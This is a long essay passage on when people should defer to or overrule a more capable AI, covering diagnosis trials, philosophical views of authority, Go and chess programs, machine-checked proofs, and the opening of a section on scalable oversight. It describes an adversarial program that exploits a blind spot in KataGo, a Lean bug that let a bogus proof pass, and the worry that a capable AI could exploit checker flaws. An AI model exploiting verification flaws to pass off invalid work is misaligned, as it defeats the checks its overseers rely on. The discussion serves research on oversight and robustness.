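Suppose an AI and a doctor make independent errors on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 75 percent. Only the AI is right in 22.5 percent of cases, and only the doctor is right in 7.5 percent, so the AI is right in 75 percent of their disagreements. But if the doctor knows the patient's condition well and is right 95 percent of the time on such cases, while the AI is still right 90 percent of the time, those figures become 4.5 and 9.5 percent. The AI is then right in only 32 percent of disagreements, and the doctor should overrule it.

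A doctor should overrule the AI whenever she is more likely than it is to be right about a particular case, whatever her average accuracy. The difficulty is knowing which cases those are. Suppose she is right in 95 percent of the fifth of her cases that she knows well and 70 percent of the rest, an average of 75 percent, while the AI is right in 90 percent of both kinds. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 90 cases in a hundred right. If she overrules it only on the familiar fifth, she gets 91. But if she is overconfident and treats half of her cases as familiar, she gets 85.

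When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, errors they share make the AI more likely to be right when they disagree. The same blurred scan, for example, might mislead both. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctor is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2.5 percent of cases. If both are wrong in 8 percent of cases instead, with the same accuracies, the AI is right in 89 percent of their disagreements, because most of its mistakes fall on cases the doctor also gets wrong. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. An answer they agree on is right 96 percent of the time with independent errors, but only 90 percent with the shared errors, which is no better than the AI's answer alone.

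Doctors can create shared errors by telling the AI what they think. If the AI then repeats a doctor's diagnosis, its agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyze each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested that the opinion influenced the analysis anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this effect by giving a model the same cases with no clinician's opinion, with an expert's, and with a poor one, and measuring how far its answers echoed the opinion.

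A doctor may be right to overrule an AI that is usually more accurate than she is if she has information it lacks. Suppose she knows that a patient has stopped taking the tablets listed in his chart. The AI's 90 percent record comes from patients whose charts were mostly accurate, so that record is a poor guide to how well the AI will do with this patient. She could also tell the AI about the tablets and ask again.

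How common the disease is matters too. Suppose one patient in ten has it, and the accuracy figures describe how well the doctor and the AI read the scan before taking that rate into account. If the AI reads the scan as showing the disease and the doctor reads it as clear, the patient has only a 25 percent chance of having the disease. Together, the two readings favor disease by three to one, but the odds before the scan were nine to one against it.

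### Who can tell when the AI is wrong

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, counted overrides. At a hospital in Seoul, 13 ear doctors classified 100 images of eardrums as chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they classified the same images again, in a new order, and were shown an image-recognition system's answers. The system was right on 95 of the 100 images. The last two columns of the table cover only readings in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

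| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | AI verdicts rejected | Right after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 26 | 11 |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 30 | 14 |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 48 | 8 |

With three categories, the doctor and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so the doctors' accuracy when they rejected the AI's verdict should be compared with the AI's accuracy on the same images, not with 50%. Yi and colleagues don't report the AI's accuracy on those images, but their counts imply that it was right in between 64 and 69 of the 104 verdicts that the doctors rejected. The doctors were right in 33. The junior residents lost the most by overruling the AI, with 8 right answers where the AI had at least 30.

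The professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and the AI was right in 12 to 14. Over all the images on which a professor first disagreed with the AI, the AI was right about four times in five, but it was right only about half the time on those where the professor still rejected its answer. The professors therefore had some ability to pick out the cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong, but not enough to gain by overruling it.

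Yi and colleagues also found 33 readings in which a doctor's first answer was correct and matched the AI's, but the second was wrong. They attribute these errors to the ordinary inconsistency of a person reading the same image twice. That is probably right, but the AI's correct answer was available to the doctor each time, and following it would have prevented the error.

Every doctor in the study read the images alone first, so practice or memory may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also excluded any image that their two expert annotators disagreed on, and a professor's experience might have helped most on those images.

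*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that citations can make doctors more willing to accept a language model's advice without making them better at judging whether it is right. With the model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They took its advice 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it 65 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they accepted correct advice more often (77 percent, up from 34 without one) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35 percent, down from 92).

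Explanations may not protect doctors from bad AI advice either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's output did not significantly help them.

### Where people improved on the AI

People have also sometimes improved on AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In the first, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI got alone. In the second, people identifying birds in photographs got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are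 also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Combining the doctor's and the AI's answers statistically is more dependable than letting doctors overrule the AI. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarizes a study in which combining one clinician with one language model produced more accurate diagnoses than either did alone, probably because people and models make different kinds of errors. In a simple model with yes-or-no answers, combining can't improve accuracy if the AI is the better judge of every case, because it is then always best to take the AI's answer. The gain must come from cases where the doctor is stronger, or from questions with many possible answers, where one party's second choice can support the other's first.

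Doctors might also learn when to overrule the AI if they found out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. In those conditions, human–AI combinations beat the better of the human or AI alone by an estimated 0.12, compared with a loss of 0.17 in the others, although neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when participants learned the correct answers and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

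This fits the bookkeeper's problem with her calculator, since an explanation is not much use to someone who never learns whether such explanations go with right answers. But even with feedback, people may not notice that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into strong and weak responders to a medicine. The physicians treated the patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but they still had trouble learning that the AI was wrong.

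### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Calculations of when a doctor should overrule an AI treat the AI's verdict as one piece of evidence to weigh against the doctor's own. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to treat a better judge. Linda Zagzebski extends the idea behind Raz's pre-emption thesis from action to belief. She argues that an authority's belief that something is true gives a person a reason to believe it that replaces her other reasons "and is not simply added to them" (quoted in McMyler 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*). Raz himself came to hold that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. On the rival total evidence view, the expert's word may count for a great deal, but the hearer should still add it to whatever else she knows.

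McMyler doubts that pre-emption makes sense for belief. Raz's pre-emptive reasons are second-order reasons, which are reasons about how to treat other reasons, and McMyler can't see how a reason for belief could be one. He also points out that someone who copies a neighbor's gardening methods because she trusts the neighbor's judgment is not obeying anyone.

The two views often lead to the same diagnosis but differ about how sure the doctor should be. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 75 percent, on every kind of case and with independent errors. She should adopt the AI's answer under both views. If the AI's verdict replaces her own reasons, she should be 90 percent sure of it every time. If she combines its verdict with her own judgment, she should be 96 percent sure when she and the AI agree, and only 75 percent sure when they don't. That difference could determine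 whether she orders another test before an operation.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against what he calls AI Preemptionism, the view that the output of a recognized AI authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a belief. He grants that the view has a strong argument from track records, much like the one for accepting every ruling of the farmers' arbitrator. He has three objections:

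- Experts sometimes overlook things that a layperson knows. Users of an AI with an excellent record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and its opacity makes that assumption hard to correct.
- Pre-emption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Human experts often give themselves away by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.
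- People who give up their own grounds for a belief need something in their place. A human expert can usually be asked for reasons, while many AI systems return only a verdict.

Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as a contributory reason to combine with their own. He would have them defer to a recognized AI authority unless the question lies outside its validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons the AI plausibly did not consider. He argues that this gives experts a way to keep their skills in practice and a reason to keep control that doesn't depend on moral claims about responsibility. He accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities.

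A pre-emptionist can reply that this rule is pre-emption with some sensible exceptions. The first three concern whether the AI is a reliable authority on the question, and pre-emptionists don't tell anyone to defer to an unreliable one. They can accept the fourth by saying that the AI's verdict replaces only the reasons that went into it, so the doctor who knows about the tablets may still act on what she knows. Apart from these exceptions, Lange's doctor defers, and if she reads the same scan differently from the AI, her reading has no effect on the diagnosis she adopts.

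This reply seems right about which diagnosis the doctor should adopt, but it doesn't settle how confident she should be. If she ignores that she read the scan differently, she will be 90 percent sure of answers that are right only 75 percent of the time. The total evidence view is better on confidence. Pre-emption is more plausible as a policy for people who cannot weigh the evidence well.

The trials give that policy some support. In the kidney trial, the AI alone scored almost 20 points higher than doctors who were free to weigh its suggestions against their own view, so those doctors would have done better by adopting its answer every time. But their poor weighing doesn't show that the total evidence view is the wrong standard for belief, since people can apply a correct standard badly.

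The trials also leave out the doctor's best reason for overruling, which is knowing something about the patient that the AI doesn't. In a written case, the doctor and the AI read the same prepared text, so Lange's fourth exception almost never arises. Bentegeac and colleagues say that their cases differ substantially from real clinical data, and they decline to conclude that AI should diagnose patients by itself. None of these trials randomly assigned some doctors to defer and others to weigh the evidence, and none ran long enough to show whether doctors who always defer lose the skill to notice when they shouldn't.

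A hospital could ask a doctor to record her diagnosis before she sees the AI's, then combine the two with a formula based on the past accuracy of each. This would use her evidence without depending on her to judge how much weight it should get, but the hospital would need to find out which of them had been right in enough cases of each kind.

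## Go and chess programs: which mistakes a weaker player can see

Doctors who overruled a more accurate AI often did worse as a result, because they had to judge which of its verdicts were wrong. Raz's exception for clear mistakes, if he allows one, would be easier to apply, because people can spot such mistakes without repeating the reasoning behind them. In his example, a sum, the person checking the total understands addition as well as the person who worked it out. Go and chess are a harder test, because programs play both games far better than any human and developed much of their skill by playing against themselves. Nobody has to obey a Go program, but a player who had agreed to make whatever moves it chose would need to know when a move looks wrong enough to refuse.

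### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, and won four. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board.

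Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, called move 37 very surprising. His partner, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. According to *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong forum discussion, live Go broadcasts usually pair an expert with someone who acts the fool and asks questions, and Redmond was the expert. So the suggestion of a mistake came from the weaker player. Google Arts & Culture adds that one commentator thought they might be seeing "an original move" and double-checked his screens for a mistake.

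Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October. *The Move That No Human Would Play* (2016) recounts that he said, "It's not a human move," and called it beautiful. Redmond described the move as creative and unique, and An Younggil, another professional, found it rare and intriguing. It is less certain whether the move won the game. The Google exhibit includes a verdict that it was the critical move, and Lee said he never felt he was ahead. But An thought that Lee had answered it exquisitely and that control of the game shifted several times afterwards.

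Spectators also misread AlphaGo because it played to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. One of its creators explained that it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20. Late in the same game, its 167th move seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. An suggested that such a move might be better read as a declaration of victory. Someone who judges moves by the points they gain will count many of these as errors, although they don't reduce AlphaGo's chance of winning.

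In the fifth game AlphaGo again made an early move that looked wrong. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was a mistake or "a creative and effective new move". Demis Hassabis, one of AlphaGo's creators, said that the program had made a bad mistake early in the game. Redmond speculated that it had missed a long sequence that human players learn as a pattern but that is hard to work out from scratch. AlphaGo won this game too, so a win doesn't prove that every odd move in the game was good.

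### How much an odd look is worth

Suppose a spectator objects to 60 percent of a player's errors and 5 percent of the player's good moves. If the player errs on one move in ten, then out of a thousand moves the spectator will object to 60 errors and 45 good moves, so 57 percent of his objections are right. If a much stronger player errs on one move in two hundred, the spectator will object to 3 errors and about 50 good moves, so less than 6 percent of his objections are right. He is as good at spotting errors as before, but the stronger player makes fewer of them, and he still objects to good moves at the same rate.

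Even this overstates how often the spectator's objections are right. A stronger player probably makes fewer errors that the spectator can recognize, and more good moves that the spectator has never seen before. If 10 percent of good moves look wrong to the spectator, only about 3 percent of his objections are right.

Raz's sum avoids this problem because the whole-number total that reveals the error can never be correct, however good the calculator is. A sign that appears on only one good move in ten thousand is nearly as useful, since a spectator who relied on it would be right in 97 percent of his objections, even to the stronger player's moves. Move 37 looked wrong because strong humans didn't play such moves, but a good move can easily be one that strong humans don't play.

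Raz's exception therefore depends on how rarely the apparent fault turns up in correct directives. A person's feeling that a mistake is obvious doesn't measure this, especially if she learned what looks obvious by watching weaker judges.

### A blunder that beginners can see

KataGo is a Go program that many enthusiasts and professionals use to practice and analyze games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and more steps of search make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Their program beat it at that setting in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

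The program that beat KataGo is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a novice's rank on a public server after more than 2,300 games. It wins by creating a rare kind of position in which KataGo does not detect that it is about to lose a large group of stones. A Go expert on the team analyzed one such game and found that KataGo could have saved the group until its opponent's move 189. Any human who played at KataGo's normal level would have found the saving move easily, and the expert thought that someone who had played for a few months or less might have found it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of these games, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture, so it did not help in finding the error.

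Human players can repeat the result. The expert on the team learned the approach from game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since beaten several more leading Go programs in a similar way.

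Unlike Hurd's calculator, which does easy sums well and fails on hard ones, KataGo handles positions that defeat the best professionals but fails on some that beginners find easy. Someone who tested it only on difficult positions could have missed the fault.

The blunder also fits Raz's description of a clear mistake. To spot it, a beginner only has to see that one group of stones is in danger, without working out who is winning or what the best move on the whole board is. This is far less to work through than a whole game, since in the 50 lost games Wang and colleagues examined, the group was on average six to eight moves from capture when KataGo had its last chance to win.

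KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before. They weren't aware of it themselves until their program found it. Such positions are very uncommon in normal play, and a beginner who met one would have had good reason to distrust her own judgment, since she often misjudges whether stones are safe and KataGo was almost certain that it was winning. The same reasoning would have stopped her from "correcting" move 37 and from correcting this blunder. To trust what she sees, she needs to know that KataGo is unreliable in this kind of position.

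People did know about some other weaknesses in Go programs. The programs have trouble with the ladder, a long forced chase that is often the first tactic a beginner learns, and they sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured. KataGo's developer, David Wu, dealt with both by adding ordinary algorithms that check for these situations and pass the results to the neural network. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a flaw they don't know about.

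### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from the dangerous kind of position. By May 2023 the original opponent, which had been winning almost every game, won none of 400 games against a repaired version. Wang and colleagues then trained this opponent further, and it used a variation on its old approach to win 47 percent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 steps per move.

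Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own further training on such positions. The second put an older version of KataGo through nine rounds in which it and its opponent took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type KataGo uses. They trained a new opponent against each of the resulting programs.

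| Program | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Older KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The new program was about as strong as top human players at this level of search, and KataGo was much stronger. Another opponent found an unrelated weakness in KataGo's December 2023 version and won 91 percent of games at 512 steps, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

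The repairs protected the programs well against opponents they had already met, and new opponents took more computation to train. One new opponent beat the version from the nine rounds in 81 percent of games at 512 steps but only 4 percent at 4,096. But none of the repaired programs resisted this blunder as well as a human does. The newest of them dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether KataGo still has the weakness in 2026.

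The new opponents mostly won with variations on the old attack that the repaired programs failed to recognize. To human players, these variations look only slightly different and are about as easy to defend against as the original. A beginner who knows this kind of mistake can therefore still catch it after a repair has changed the details, so her knowledge stays useful longer than a list of KataGo's past errors would.

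### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A weaker player can also get better at judging a stronger one. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

Researchers looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that went with a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if another AI system that lacked the idea could learn and use it. They then turned these ideas into chess puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they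 understood its plans.

In one example position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage. A grandmaster who saw the queen move without the lesson might well think it too slow.

Lessons like these could make a strong program's good moves look wrong less often. Suppose that after these lessons, only 1 percent of the stronger player's good moves look wrong to the spectator from the earlier example, down from 5 percent. If he still notices 60 percent of the real errors, his objections are right 23 percent of the time, up from less than 6 percent.

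But Schut and colleagues measured agreement with AlphaZero, and a student can also learn to agree with a teacher's errors. If the program's mistakes came to seem natural to the spectator too, and he noticed only 10 percent of them, his objections would be right less than 5 percent of the time. He would agree with the program much more often than before the lessons, but catch only a sixth as many of its errors. A test of whether teaching narrows the checking gap would need to include positions in which AlphaZero is wrong.

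The study is also small, and its puzzles came from ideas the researchers had selected for being teachable, at least to a machine, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues chose leading grandmasters partly because the ideas might be just beyond what such players could work out on their own. A club player might learn much less from the same puzzles.

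### Which mistakes to look for

A player who refused every KataGo move that looked bad to her would mostly refuse good moves. If she refused only when KataGo neglected a group of the dangerous kind, she would usually be right. Raz's exception therefore still applies when the AI is far more accurate than the person, provided that people know which kinds of mistake they can reliably recognize.

On Raz's theory, knowing where a program blunders only limits the scope of the program's authority, as a driver's knowledge of cars does in his example. The program could have no authority over a player's moves where it is known to blunder, but its directives would still replace her own reasons everywhere else.

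Hurd could answer that somebody must have weighed the reasons to find out where the program blunders. Wang and colleagues did, and they used about 14 percent as much computing power on their program as KataGo's own training had taken. But they needed to do this only once, and every other player can now use what they found. This weakens Hurd's claim that each subject has to keep checking for herself. Most players therefore learn the limits of KataGo's authority from an adviser, and they need some reason to trust that adviser.

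In Go, they can get that reason by watching the stones come off the board. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people can establish the truth there more easily than in science or medicine. Most practical directives have nothing like a final score. A taxpayer who thinks she has found a clear mistake in a tax law can't check by playing it to the end like a game, and if the economy improves afterwards, other causes may explain it.

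She can still catch mistakes that are visible without any result, as the whole-number total was. A rule may contradict itself, or an order may send a driver over a bridge that no longer exists. A more capable source should make fewer such mistakes, and someone who checks only for these will miss any mistake that can be seen only from its results.

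## AI-written proofs that a machine can check

Computers can now check some mathematical proofs almost as mechanically as a person checks the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them. Some of these proofs were written by AI systems, and no human fully understands them.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another, in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every definition and step, written in a language with exact rules so that a program can test whether each step follows from earlier ones. Software for writing and testing such proofs is called a proof assistant. Many mathematicians use a proof assistant called Lean, which grew out of the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura's work at Microsoft.

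In a presentation on Lean, de Moura uses a theorem about odd numbers. He defines a number n as odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The theorem is that the square of an odd number is also odd. To prove it, somebody has to find a number whose double, plus one, equals n². The number 2k² + 2k works, because

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

Thinking of 2k² + 2k takes a little insight, but checking it only takes multiplying out by fixed rules. A longer proof has more steps, but checking them doesn't require knowing how anyone thought of them.

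In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks each proof. A much larger part of the software turns the author's shorthand into tiny steps for the kernel to test. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing how to run the business.

Human referees struggle with very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can pack spheres more tightly than grocers stack oranges. After four years, the twelve referees would say only that they were 99 percent sure of it. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014. People can also check a proof by computer without understanding all of it. According to Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof-checking software, Johan Commelin's team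 verified and simplified a difficult proof by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

### What the companies claimed and what others found

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody could settle whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that it can. The company released a written paper and a Lean proof. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

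Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, some to repair proofs and others only to clarify conditions. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs.

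About 2 percent of the manuscripts in the collection have been withdrawn or revised. The share with errors could be much higher, because these were only the first corrections and specialists need a long time to read hundreds of papers. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs, and OpenAI concedes that some of those may be flawed.

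Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Readers have to rely partly on the model's record for results that haven't been formally checked, and a list of successes is a poor guide to that record. Publishing the failures would make no difference to whether a formally checked result is correct.

One of the October papers proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but he doubts that anybody understands the proof. Nobody had verified it by late November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru (*FT*, 2026).

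Outsiders could check even less of a later claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

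The best-checked of these results came from a different company. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary written proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

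### What people still have to judge

A week before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann proof. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording. Two separate programs confirmed that he had proved that statement.

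Statements need this care because the kernel checks only whether a theorem follows from its definitions. Suppose someone formalising the theorem about odd numbers types 2k × 1 instead of 2k + 1. The even numbers now count as "odd", and since their squares are also even, the theorem still has a valid proof and Lean will accept it without warning. The result is true but isn't the theorem its author intended. A careful reader of the definition will notice the slip, but a research theorem may depend on a long chain of definitions.

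Readers don't have to inspect everything, though. Earlier in 2026, Claude spent eleven days writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic says people wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Claude proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. A badly worded intermediate theorem can't make the final one false, because the kernel accepts the final theorem only if its proof is valid. So readers need to check the one-line statement and the definitions it uses.

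The position is different for someone who wants to know whether a written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that they didn't match. One lemma is about reversing a certain kind of differentiation. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the result requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, because its proof uses a different series. Lean therefore verified a weaker lemma than the one in the paper.

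This mismatch doesn't undermine the main theorem, since the Lean proof needs only lemmas strong enough to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT an argument about a cubic polynomial that relied on a wrong factorisation, and asked for the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

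Readers also have to decide whether a correctly stated theorem answers their question. OpenAI's result is about fluids pushed by a smooth outside force. The Clay Institute's official formulation allows such a force, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

Finally, the checker itself may be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean mark a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Such bugs matter more when a capable AI writes the proofs, because it may find a flaw that no honest mathematician would run into, much as a specially trained opponent found KataGo's blind spot. For the Riemann proof, the communities used several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these came with formal proofs, relative to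 standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect.

### Checking without weighing the reasons again

Formal proofs meet Hurd's demand for continual checking without anyone having to redo the reasoning. People can check each proof separately, so they don't have to infer that the hard cases are right from a sample of easy ones.

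The mathematical ability of the person checking hardly matters. Somebody who can't follow a line of the Riemann proof can still run a checker on it, whereas the bookkeeper's tests of her calculator lost their value as her arithmetic got worse. Xataka reports that one checker took 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads.

The AI's reliability matters much less too. Suppose only one in a hundred of an AI's formal proofs is valid, and the checker accepts every valid proof and one in a million of the invalid ones. A proof that passes then has about a 99.99 percent chance of being valid. In Raz's terms, the checker makes nearly every invalid step a clear mistake, even one that might be subtle in ordinary writing.

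Hurd could reply that the kernel repeats the reasoning by going through every step. It does, but her objection was to repetition by the authority's own subjects, and a proof-checking program isn't subject to any authority.

But this doesn't give Raz an example of legitimate authority. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis after running a checker isn't obeying Claude or Alpöge or taking their word for it. If Alpöge had announced the opposite result without a proof, she would have had no comparable reason to believe him. She doesn't need to think the author is honest, either. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denied. A reader who believes the accusation can still accept the theorem. Where checking is this easy, people can use a stronger judge's answers without treating it as an authority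 of any kind.

Most people won't run a checker and will rely on those who have, treating the Lean and Mathlib communities as theoretical authorities on whether the proof is valid. But dozens of people have compiled the Riemann code and reported the same result, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can do the same. This is a better reason for trust than the credentials Hurd would have people use to choose their advisers.

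### Directives that have no proof

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions and axioms. Mathematicians largely agree on these before they know which theorems follow, but most practical directives have no such agreed starting point.

Suppose an AI directs a city to close a bridge to cars. Its reasons include a forecast of where the traffic will go, an estimate of how many accidents the closure will prevent, and a judgment about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury. Engineers could write these into Lean as assumptions and prove that, if they hold, closing the bridge is the best option. Lean's kernel would confirm the deduction, but councillors who oppose the closure would probably dispute the assumptions, saying that drivers won't take the route in the forecast or that the AI gives too little weight to delay.

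Nobody can prove from mathematical axioms what drivers will do, and people may have to close the bridge to find out. Waiting doesn't settle the trade-off between delay and injuries, because two councillors who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Sometimes people also disagree about what a word means. In the farmers' case, it would be easy to prove that a line lies midway between two fences, but the farmers were arguing about whether such a line is fair, and defining "fair" as "midway" in Lean would assume the answer.

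Some practical questions have parts that people can state precisely. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use similar methods to confirm that chip designs work, and that French researchers have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof might show that such software pays every family what the rules prescribe, but it wouldn't show that the rules give enough to the families who need help.

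An AI could attach machine-checkable proofs to its directives, which would narrow the checking gap for the parts they cover. But people might think they had checked the whole directive, when the most likely mistakes were in its assumptions. They would need another method to judge those, and researchers have proposed having AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge.

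## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is to have AI systems debate before a weaker judge. Another is a chain in which people supervise a modest system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Experiments on both give some idea of how much a judge can still check as the capability gap grows, though they often use a weak AI model in place of a human judge.

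### Overseers and opponents

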